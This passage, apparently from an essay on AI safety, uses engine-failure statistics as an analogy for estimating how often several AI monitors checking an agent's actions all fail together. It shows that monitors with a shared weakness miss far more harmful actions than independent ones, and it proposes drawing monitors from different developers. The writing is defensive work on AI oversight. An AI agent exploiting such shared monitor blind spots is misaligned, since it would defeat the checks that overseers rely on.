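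The limits on engine shutdowns suggest a way to estimate the chance of a disaster before it happens. Single-engine failures are common enough to count, and their rate gives an estimate of the chance of losing both engines. An AI company could similarly measure how often each of its safeguards fails and estimate how often they would all fail at once.

Suppose two monitors check an agent's actions, and each misses 1 harmful action in 100. If their mistakes are independent, both will miss 1 harmful action in 10,000. But if half of each monitor's misses come from a weakness they share, both will miss about 1 in 200, or 50 times as many.

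Shared weaknesses are plausible because, as monika_j and Hobbhahn note, developers often build monitors from their own internal models. An AI company could use another developer's model as its second monitor, much as an airline can assign a different technician to each engine. The company would still have to test both monitors on the same harmful actions to find out whether they make different mistakes.
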